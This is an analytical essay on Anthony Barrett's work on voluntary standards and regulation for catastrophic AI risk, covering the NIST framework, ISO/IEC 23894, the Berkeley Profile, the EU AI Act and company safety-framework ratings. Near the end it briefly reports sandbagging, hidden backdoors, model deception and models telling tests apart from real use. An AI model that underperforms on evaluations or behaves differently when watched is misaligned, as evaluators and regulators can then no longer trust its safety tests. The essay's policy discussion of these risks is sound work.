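# Anthony Barrett on voluntary standards and regulation for catastrophic AI risk

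## Barrett's career and the standards he works with

Anthony (Tony) Barrett is a risk analyst who writes guidance on how developers should manage the dangers of AI. His main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that does very severe harm to society as a whole, such as mass casualties or loss of control of an AI system. He works mostly through voluntary standards and guidance, which developers can adopt immediately and lawmakers can later make binding. He and his co-authors have also called for such standards to be mandatory and enforced.

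### Career

Barrett attended Carnegie Mellon University's doctoral programme in engineering and public policy. At the Society for Risk Analysis's annual meeting in 2010, he met Seth Baum, who also wanted to build a career on catastrophic risk. In 2011 the two launched a research organisation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), and Barrett became its Director of Research. GCRI's *Meet The Team Tuesdays* includes Baum's account of how they met.

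He left that post to become a Senior Technical Advisor at the National Risk Management Center, part of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Baum announced the move in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* and said Barrett would stay with GCRI as an adviser. The notice is undated, but CISA has existed only since November 2018. By 2022 Barrett was commenting on federal AI guidance with colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. He described that guidance and related standards as his main focus, particularly where they touch on AI safety and catastrophic risks.

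Barrett's slides for an October 2023 talk, *Future Proof?* (Barrett, 2023), list him as a visiting scholar at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and a senior policy analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organisation. His best-known work from this period is the guidance *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), usually shortened to the Berkeley Profile. Its title page, dated January 2025, still lists him at the Center but notes that some of the affiliations may be former ones.

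His position in 2026 is less certain. In February 2026 the Center published another profile, for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, named six authors, five of whom had written the 2025 document with Barrett, but did not name him. That alone does not show that he has left Berkeley, and an undated contributor biography, Tech Policy Press' *Anthony M. Barrett*, describes him as a visiting scholar there who lives in Washington.

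### What a standard is, and who writes it

Professional standards writers use the word "standard" narrowly. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. NIST distinguishes such documents from the voluntary guidelines that it and other agencies issue themselves.

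By that definition, ISO/IEC 23894 is the only standard among the three documents at the centre of Barrett's work. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) is agency guidance, and the Berkeley Profile is university guidance. Barrett and his co-authors use the word more loosely and count the NIST framework among the "standards" they adapt. The difference matters legally because European law gives special weight to certain formal standards but not to a university's guidance, however good.

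Formal standards are written by committees with members from companies, governments, universities and civil society. Much of the work on AI happens in SC 42, a committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). NIST describes government agencies as one set of participants among many in the US system. In June 2026, for example, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited volunteers, in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), to help write a framework for the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, endorsed the project, and ANSI planned a public session on it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Companies therefore help draft the standards for their own conduct. They know the technology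 best, and they also have an interest in what the standards require of them.

Reaching consensus on standards takes time, and AI standards lag behind the technology. NIST reports that participants have repeatedly asked for standards on some topics as soon as possible, but also for expertise from a much wider range of people, and these requests conflict. It is testing a faster process in which its staff collect comments, write a "zero draft" and give it to a standards body once it is well developed.

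"Voluntary" means that no one is legally required to use the document and no authority penalises those who ignore it. Organisations can still face other pressure to use it. A customer may require a standard in a contract, and Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, observes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

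In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a framework, and NIST released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023. It covers all kinds of AI in all sectors and treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Its core consists of four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which NIST divides into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes something that should be true of a well-run organisation but largely leaves open how to achieve it.

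To illustrate the functions, suppose a company is about to release a large language model and worries that someone might use it to help build a biological weapon.

- **Govern** is about the organisation itself: its policies, its culture and who answers for what. One subcategory has executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. In the example, a senior executive and not just the engineering team would answer for the release.
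- **Map** establishes the context and what could go wrong in it. One subcategory asks for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact that the organisation identifies. The company would write down the weapons scenario, with an estimate of how likely it is and how many people it could harm.
- **Measure** is testing and tracking. One subcategory has the organisation choose its metrics starting with the most significant risks, and document any risk that it will not or cannot measure. The company would test how far the model helps with the hard steps of making a weapon, and record what those tests leave unanswered.
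- **Manage** turns the results into decisions. One subcategory calls for a determination of whether development or deployment should proceed at all. The company would release the model, add safeguards first, or hold it back.

Governance applies across all the other functions. After setting it up, most users would start with Map, but NIST does not intend the functions and their subcategories as a checklist. An organisation may take the functions in a different order and use only some of the subcategories.

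One passage in NIST's framework directly addresses catastrophic risk, and Barrett has quoted it in both his 2023 slides and the Berkeley Profile. NIST writes that if an AI system poses an unacceptable level of risk, which includes any catastrophic risk, work on the system and its use "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the danger well enough. This is strong language for a voluntary document, but its practical force is weaker because NIST sets no level of risk tolerance and expects organisations to define a reasonable one where no established guideline exists. Two companies could follow the framework faithfully and halt development at very different levels of risk. NIST also concedes that using the framework alone will not provide the appropriate incentives, which have to come from an organisation's senior leaders.

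In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the text, and NIST was still revising it in mid-2026. The Berkeley Profile follows the numbering of the 2023 edition, including a category on workforce diversity, so its authors would probably have to rework parts of it after a new edition.

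### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2023, within weeks of the NIST framework. It gives guidance to organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* explains that readers should use it with ISO 31000, the general ISO guideline on risk management from 2018. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), a catalogue entry for the identical European edition, describes the standard as following the structure of ISO 31000 and adding considerations specific to AI.

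So ISO/IEC 23894 mainly adds compatibility with existing practice. A bank or manufacturer that already manages risk under ISO 31000 can extend the same process to AI, in any country. ISO/IEC 23894 also has a formal status that the NIST framework lacks, because it went through an international consensus procedure. But it is still guidance. Auditors instead certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard in the same family that sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system.

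### What a profile is, and what the Berkeley Profile covers

Both documents are deliberately general. They apply to a tool that sorts job applications as much as to the largest language model, so they cannot cover the problems of either in depth. A profile adds that detail. NIST uses the term for an application of the framework's functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting, such as hiring or fair housing. Some profiles describe how an organisation manages its risks today, while "target" profiles describe the outcomes it should reach. "Cross-sectoral" profiles cover a technology that many industries share, such as large language models. NIST prescribes no template, and outside groups can write their own profiles.

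The Berkeley Profile is a cross-sectoral target profile for general-purpose AI models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Version 1.0 came out in November 2023, and the current version, 1.1, which Barrett wrote with seven co-authors, came out in January 2025. They go through the NIST subcategories and add guidance for these models. For example, where NIST asks only that an organisation determine and document its risk tolerance, Barrett and colleagues ask developers to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. They single out nine such steps as a minimum. A companion document links the guidance to the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 and the EU's AI Act.

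The authors had three features of these models in mind. Many other products depend on a single model, so one flaw can spread widely. The models make malicious work easier, from disinformation to weapons. And large models often have abilities or weaknesses that their makers did not expect. The possible severe harms they list include discrimination repeated across many systems, damage to democratic processes, simultaneous failures, help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control of an AI system. They treat harms to individuals and catastrophic harms together, partly because small harms can add up to a very large one and partly because catastrophes tend to harm disadvantaged people most.

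The guidance is mainly for developers of the largest and most capable models, whatever the developer's size or business model. It applies to both companies and research projects, and it covers models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download as well as models kept for internal use. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use parts of the guidance, as can evaluators and regulators. It does not cover developers of small, single-purpose systems.

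By Barrett's count, more than 70 people gave input or feedback on version 1.0, and the team held several workshops and published two full drafts. Some of the guidance is based on what leading developers, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Hugging Face, were already doing. That makes it realistic, but it also means the guidance relies on the practices of a young industry, and Barrett and colleagues name the immaturity of best practice as one of its main limitations. Another difficulty with downloadable models is that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer shut down the systems others build with them, so some controls available for a hosted model do not work.

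### Soft law and hard law

Soft law means norms and guidance that carry no legal penalty but that organisations have reasons to follow, such as reputation, customer demand or the wish to be ready for regulation. Hard law means binding requirements that an authority can enforce. Barrett and colleagues classify their Profile as soft law. They intend it for developers, who would have incentives to follow it, and for regulators, who can draw on it when they write hard law.

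In his 2023 slides, Barrett argued that both top-down and bottom-up routes lead to standards. In the top-down route, such as the EU AI Act, a legislature first creates legal authority and leaves many important details to later standards. In the bottom-up route, such as the NIST framework, workable practices come first.

### How the EU AI Act joins the two

The AI Act is a regulation that binds companies directly in every EU country. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, as Dhiman sets out. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk" uses, such as credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

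Article 53 of the Act contains the main duties on every provider of a general-purpose model:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- to give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
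- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risk from the most capable models that could have a significant impact across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Barrett and his co-authors regard models with systemic risk as roughly the same as what they call frontier models, but their guidance, unlike the Act, also covers models used only for research.

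For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

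These duties are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaks them. But Article 55 states them briefly, without specifying which tests are enough or how much risk may remain after mitigation. A code of practice and harmonised standards supply that detail. Providers may sign the code and rely on it to demonstrate that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request and the EU cites in its Official Journal. A company that follows one enjoys a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume it complies with the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 would need such a citation to confer this presumption.

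Both documents are voluntary, but a provider that uses neither must still show the Commission that it complies with the duty by some other adequate means.

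## What Barrett argues in his own documents

Barrett proposes that experts write usable guidance first, that developers have reasons to follow it, and that lawmakers then make it compulsory. He and his co-authors developed this argument between 2021 and 2025 in comments to NIST, a long paper, a slide deck, a policy brief, an article and the Berkeley Profile. The result would resemble the arrangement under the EU AI Act, where the law sets the duty and a voluntary document can supply the detail, except that the guidance would come before the law.

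Barrett wrote nearly all of this with co-authors. Only the October 2023 slides state that the views are his own. The other texts show what he was willing to sign, but not which author first made an argument or cared most about it.

### Starting with guidance that is ready

In 2021 NIST asked the public what its planned framework should contain. In their reply that September, Barrett and five Berkeley colleagues asked NIST to cover global catastrophic risks alongside risks to democracy and human rights. They saw substantial difficulties in dealing with risks to society through a voluntary framework, and suggested that NIST coordinate its guidance with other instruments, such as structured audits and certification before deployment in high-risk settings.

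In April 2022, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) told NIST in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* that its first full draft did not sufficiently cover systemic and societal risks. They asked the agency to restore a passage from an earlier concept paper about unlikely events with very large consequences. They also objected to a sentence that presented the framework as responding to new risks as they emerge. They agreed that adapting along the way often suits uncertain risks, but argued that it is inadequate on its own for a known hazard whose effects would be catastrophic and irreversible. They added that dealing with a risk early costs less than dealing with it late.

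If developers should act early, they need guidance before the science is complete. Two months later Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, proposed a way to provide it. They drafted small, tractable pieces of guidance that NIST could insert into its framework, and set aside topics that needed more work. They considered guidance on four topics ready for the first edition:

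- identifying unintended uses and misuses of a system;
- including factors that could lead to catastrophe in the scope and time frame of risk assessments;
- identifying and mitigating risks to human rights;
- reporting risk factors, including catastrophic ones.

The authors put harder topics on a roadmap for later editions, including ways to measure whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals, how widely people could adapt it, and whether it could improve itself. They also called for a separate profile for general-purpose AI, which the Berkeley group later wrote.

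The topics Barrett and his co-authors chose suggest that developers can adopt voluntary standards quickly, though they do not say so outright. A company can begin a small, well-defined task sooner than an unsolved one, and it need not wait for a legislature. This inference is reasonable for guidance from an agency or a university, but much weaker for formal standards. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, calls for a much faster process for creating formal standards.

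By September 2022 NIST had a second draft, which included the passage on ceasing development where catastrophic risks are present. In *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) urged the agency to keep it, citing as precedent NIST's own guide to risk assessment for information systems, whose scale of impacts includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" on society. NIST kept the passage, though not necessarily because of their comments. They also wanted organisations to plan a response to every risk they identify, including the less significant ones, but the final framework asks for responses only to those "deemed high priority".

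### Why a developer would follow voluntary guidance

In *Actionable Guidance*, Barrett and colleagues suggest that insurers and courts may give companies a reason to follow the NIST framework, even though it carries no penalties. Either may expect a company that builds or uses AI in high-stakes settings to show reasonable use of the framework as part of "due care", the care that the law expects of a responsible organisation. Their model is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, also voluntary, which companies can use to help demonstrate due care for security.

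Suppose criminals use a company's model to write a computer worm, and a hospital harmed by it sues the company for negligence. The court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, but no statute specifies which tests it should have run. The court can instead compare the company's conduct with well-known public guidance. Having followed the guidance is evidence in the company's favour, and if the company ignored it, it has to explain why. An insurer can make the same comparison before agreeing to cover the company.

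The policy writer Peter Wildeford describes the same mechanism in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, without mentioning Barrett. He notes that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do, so a safety practice that experts endorse and many companies follow can become the benchmark in a lawsuit. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* also describes voluntary standards as reference points for courts and regulators, and gives the NIST framework as an example. BBB National Programs has an interest in that conclusion because it runs self-regulation schemes for industry.

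All this makes the mechanism plausible, but Barrett and his co-authors say only that it "may" happen, and they support it with an analogy. The threat of a lawsuit is also least useful against the catastrophic events that concern Barrett most, because a negligence claim follows harm and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

In the Berkeley Profile, Barrett and colleagues describe a second incentive, which concerns competition. Safety work takes time and money, so a careful developer may lose ground to a careless one. They argue that if good practice becomes the norm across the industry, developers can remain competitive without compromising on safety.

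This works only while rivals keep to the norm. Wildeford calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone gains if all companies are careful, but each can gain an advantage by cutting corners while the others do not. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, an online essay, goes further, arguing that voluntary frameworks cannot solve the problem because they contain no binding standard that overrides the race between companies. This is a strong objection to relying on norms alone, but a weaker one to Barrett's position as a whole, because he also wants the standards to become binding.

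### How the two routes meet at standards

In his 2023 slides, Barrett expects that to happen as the EU's "top-down" route, which starts with law, and NIST's "bottom-up" route, which starts with guidance, meet "in the middle with standards". He adds that standards bodies work to make documents from different places compatible.

Voluntary guidance has no authority of its own, but it can supply the technical detail that new laws often lack. For example, experts can publish voluntary guidance on how to test whether a model helps people make weapons. Developers can try the procedure, and a standards committee can then turn it into a document that a law refers to. Drafting standards is useful whether the law comes before or after, so expecting regulation is no reason to postpone it. When Barrett gave the talk, the EU was still negotiating its rules for general-purpose models, and he put a question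 mark after the prospect of US legislation.

### The three recommendations and the call for hard law

The same slides contain three recommendations for regulating the most capable general-purpose models:

1. Ensure that developers adhere to appropriate risk-management standards and guidance.
2. Ensure that models undergo sufficient evaluation before release to identify and mitigate risks of severe harm. This includes models that anyone can download, which a developer cannot withdraw afterwards.
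3. Ensure that regulations and enforcement agencies provide sufficient oversight and penalties for non-compliance.

Barrett presented these as his own views, so his support for enforcement does not appear only in joint texts. A month later, he published a policy brief for US and EU policymakers with Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke. The brief made almost the same recommendations, according to *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*, a summary from CITRIS, the University of California institute where Nonnecke works. The first recommendation is blunter in this version, which says policymakers should "require" developers to adhere to the standards.

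*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 5 December 2023) gave the fullest statement of the recommendations and rearranged them as a sequence. First, experts should develop the standards further, including evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk. Second, lawmakers should make the standards mandatory for developers of general-purpose and foundation models. Third, regulators should have enough authority and resources to enforce them. The paper offered the Berkeley Profile as a contribution to the first step only, and called standards development "just a first step".

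They also asked Congress to make appropriate standards legally binding on frontier developers. As examples of this approach, they named two 2023 bills, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act and the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. They were alarmed that several EU countries wanted to weaken or remove the AI Act's provisions on foundation models.

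Barrett and his co-authors draw a further argument from events at OpenAI, where the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. They see the upheaval as a sign of how fragile voluntary commitments are when they depend on executives' support. Their point also applies to the NIST framework, because NIST expects senior leaders to supply the incentives to use it, and a change of leadership can remove those incentives even if the guidance stays the same.

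In these texts, Barrett treats voluntary standards and law as different stages of the same project, rather than preferring voluntary standards to law. He does not say in them how long the voluntary stage should last, or what event or date should end it.

### What he has added since

Barrett's later texts mostly add detail. In *Response to NIST Request for Information Related to the AI Executive Order* (February 2024), Barrett, Newman and colleagues offered the Profile to NIST as a resource for its guidance on generative AI. They argued that rules for particular uses, such as critical infrastructure, miss problems that begin earlier. A model may acquire an unexpected ability during training, and its original developer is often better placed to deal with it than a company that later builds a product on the model.

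The same comments explain how to apply the second recommendation to downloadable models. A developer should first offer such a model without releasing its weights, wait long enough to see whether substantial harms emerge, and publish the weights only after it is confident enough in its risk management. The most capable models should have the longest and deepest evaluation, because some dangerous abilities take time to discover.

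The Berkeley Profile of January 2025 is Barrett's latest known statement of the argument. He and his co-authors finished it before 20 January, when President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that had given NIST much of its work on AI safety. It therefore doesn't show whether the change in federal policy altered his view of how guidance can become law.

### An independent case for trying practices first

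Wildeford reached a similar position in February 2025, writing from the AI Action Summit in Paris, where several companies had just published safety frameworks. He favors starting with voluntary practice mainly because regulators find it hard to write good rules for problems they do not yet understand. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews have held up clean energy projects, sometimes for four or five years. He argues that trying a practice voluntarily provides evidence that a later rule will be workable and will not backfire.

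Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent. Airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through industry associations, and these later became the basis of federal regulations. He expects AI to move in the same way from company policies to shared commitments, then to industry best practice, and to binding rules where best practice proves insufficient or too few companies follow it. Barrett and his co-authors mainly present voluntary guidance as a source of content for the law, while Wildeford also sees it as a way to test that content.

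But Wildeford doubts that AI will allow enough time. Aviation had decades to develop its standards and could learn from accidents that were terrible but limited. AI is developing much faster, and a catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the rules. He concludes that governments may have to step in earlier than usual and accept a greater risk of bad rules. Barrett's group made a related point in April 2022, when it rejected purely adaptive strategies for irreversible harms. That point also implies a limit on how long anyone should wait for voluntary practice to mature.

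### Objections and replies

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) criticize the NIST framework because companies are free to ignore it and it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. They would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that their activities stay below a threshold set by a regulator for each kind of risk. As an illustration, they suggest a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons. They compare this with nuclear power, where a reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

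One of the six authors, Evan R. Murphy, also co-wrote the Berkeley Profile and the December 2023 article, so the two proposals do not come from opposing groups. Under both, binding rules should follow voluntary ones. They differ more over who decides what risk is acceptable. In their September 2022 comments, Barrett and colleagues accepted that NIST would not prescribe a risk tolerance, since the details depend on context and regulation. The Profile has developers set their own thresholds, and the 2023 article calls for standards with criteria for unacceptable risk but does not specify how strict the criteria should be. Barrett's texts thus clearly answer the complaint that the framework is optional, but only partly answer the complaint that it sets no limit.

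Some AI safety researchers doubt that their field can support standards yet. NIST usually works with established science and agreed units of measurement, but alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, still disagree about basic concepts. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research into the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. The ITU report adds that industry tests often look for dangerous abilities, which is different from verifying that a system is safe or reliable.

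Barrett conceded much of this in his slides, saying that many properties lack effective methods of assurance and that some future standards would have to wait for better methods. In the meantime, he advised developers to record these gaps as identified risks and to choose safeguards that do not rely heavily on anything they cannot yet assure. For example, a developer that cannot tell from a model's internal workings whether the model is deceptive should not use such an inspection to justify releasing it. The developer could instead restrict who has access, or increase the scale of its models in small steps and test after each one.

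He also wanted standards that would remain useful for about ten years while taking in new evidence. For example, the Profile's first update, Version 1.1, added material on sandbagging, in which a model underperforms during tests for hazardous abilities, and on the possibility that developers may be unable to remove hidden backdoors from a model. These additions keep the guidance current, but they also describe new reasons to distrust the tests it recommends. Barrett proposes to standardise a careful procedure, but a developer can follow it completely and still have to rely on judgement when deciding about release if nobody can measure the most serious risk.

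**Standards can become box-ticking.** While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, and its co-authors warned that endorsing narrow evaluation methods could produce a "superficial checkbox exercise". Like Barrett's group, they still wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues more broadly that AI risk management, on its current path, will multiply procedures that suit large technology companies and their mostly technical experts but will not reduce harm enough.

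The Berkeley Profile offers some protection against this. Developers are supposed to use the results of its steps when they decide whether to continue with a model, and to record which safeguards they considered and why they made their choices. The Profile also recommends independent audits and reporting to regulators, users and affected communities. Commenters on version 1.0 came from government, universities and civil society as well as industry, which partly answers the concern about whose expertise counts.

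The nine minimum steps could easily become a checklist. When the Berkeley group tried the guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, it rated each step as high, medium, low or unclear using only public information, which it acknowledged was a limitation. Such ratings can suggest whether a developer carried out a step, but they cannot establish that the step made the model safer. A regulator with the power to examine test results and internal decisions could investigate whether it did, so the risk of box-ticking is another reason for Barrett's third recommendation.

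## Evidence on whether developers follow voluntary guidance

Barrett's position rests partly on the premise that developers will follow voluntary guidance. He and his Berkeley colleagues made an early check of this in 2023, when they compared four well-known models with the minimum steps in their own Profile.

### The Berkeley team's own test

Barrett and colleagues regard nine steps as the least a developer using the Profile should do. The codes refer to the matching NIST subcategories.

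1. Use the results of the other steps when deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment (Manage 1.1).
2. Take responsibility for the risk work that the developer is better placed to do than others in the supply chain (Govern 2.1).
3. Set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks (Map 1.5).
4. Identify the foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of the model, and their potential effects (Map 1.1).
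5. Identify whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
6. Use red teams and adversarial testing to find dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities (Measure 1.1).
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits, gradual increases in scale and staged release (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
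9. Report risk factors to the people they concern, including regulators, users and companies that build on the model (Govern 4.2).

In the 2023 test on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, Barrett and colleagues rated each step from Low to High, or Unclear where they found too little information. They published a second test, on newer models, with version 1.1 in January 2025.

Such ratings are weak evidence of how developers respond to guidance. The team had only public information, and it applied the steps to finished models, whereas a developer would use them while building a model. The raters had also written the guidance, so the exercise could not show whether anyone else would interpret the steps the same way. All four models in the first test were released before version 1.0 of the Profile, so a High rating would mean that the developer was already doing what the guidance later recommended.

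The sixth step is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful or reveal an ability that its developer missed. To rate a company on this step, a rater needs to know who tested the model, what they looked for and what they found. Suppose one company publishes a report in which outside chemists describe their attempts to extract instructions for a nerve agent, while another writes only that it tested its model thoroughly. The first company's report gives grounds for a High rating. The second company may have done equally good work, but an outsider cannot tell, so the fair rating is Unclear.

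Later assessments suggest that companies test for dangers they already know about but rarely promise to search for others. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies in which twelve companies say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. No company scored above 10% on open-ended red-teaming, which is meant to discover new categories of risk. An early version of OpenAI's policy included a dedicated workstream for this, but it later disappeared.

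The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A developer could therefore carry out Measure 1.1 faithfully and still release a model with a dangerous ability that its red team missed.

### How outsiders grade the companies' frameworks

The later gradings cover frontier safety frameworks, which companies write for themselves, and do not measure whether companies follow the Profile or the NIST framework. They are therefore only indirect evidence on Barrett's premise, though they can show how much of the risk management he recommends companies are willing to promise in public.

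The simplest promise companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 was to publish a framework. Twelve did so, and Stelling and colleagues list six that did not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Neither had published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two in three is a respectable result for a pledge with no penalty, but a company can publish a framework that commits it to very little.

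Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria to find out how much they commit developers to. The criteria came from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises earned more credit than phrases like "may consider". If a framework didn't address a criterion, they scored it 0%, where the Berkeley team would have written Unclear. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

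The authors acknowledge that a benchmark taken from nuclear power was bound to produce low scores in such a young industry. Their comparison between companies is more informative. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 51%, so most companies could promise considerably more by copying provisions that already exist.

Several of the criteria roughly correspond to some of Barrett's nine steps, and the companies scored much higher on some criteria than on others. Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on their protocols for deciding whether to develop or release a model, which is close to his first step. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, his third step, typically because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. The median score for safeguards against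 loss of control was 6%. So companies have adopted the decision procedure more readily than limits for when to stop. The Profile may not correct this, since it also lets each developer choose its own threshold.

Stelling and colleagues suggest different reasons for low marks in governance and risk analysis. In governance, the best practices combined would earn 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Banks have long had board risk committees and internal auditors, but most AI companies have not adopted them. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined would earn only 28%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it for frontier AI. If so, a legal mandate could fix the governance problem fairly quickly, but it couldn't supply the missing methods for risk analysis.

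The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies more broadly. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts used this evidence to assign letter grades, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The table shows the results alongside those from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the SaferAI scores.

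| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | no framework |
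| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | no framework |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | no framework |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | no framework |

The three leaders' grades barely changed in half a year, Meta's improved, and the other companies' fell. Changes in method may explain part of this, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The overall grades also reflect a view about policy, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The separate grade for safety frameworks is more useful for judging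 whether developers follow voluntary guidance.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with formal standards but does not score them. The standards include ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, the second of which is one of the two documents Barrett adapts. The standards define risk by severity and likelihood. The companies mostly define thresholds by what a model can do, and often leave out how reaching one changes the likelihood or scale of harm. However, some companies provide for outside stress-testing and for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the company frameworks with the standards, which is close to what Barrett's group tried to do in the Profile.

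These assessments agree on a lot, but they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its framework grades, and SaferAI staff co-wrote the Oxford comparison. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third.

These assessments also rely mainly on what companies publish, so they will underrate a company with careful habits and a short policy and overrate one whose staff ignore an impressive policy. The Future of Life Institute tried to address this with a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned, but it could not verify the answers. No one measured whether risk fell. Stelling and colleagues recorded whether a commitment was present but not whether it was any good, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

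### Commitments kept, changed and missed

Individual cases show more about what companies do once a promise becomes inconvenient. Anthropic did more than the law required in one case, and it also made the most discussed retreat from a promise.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to apply a matching set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

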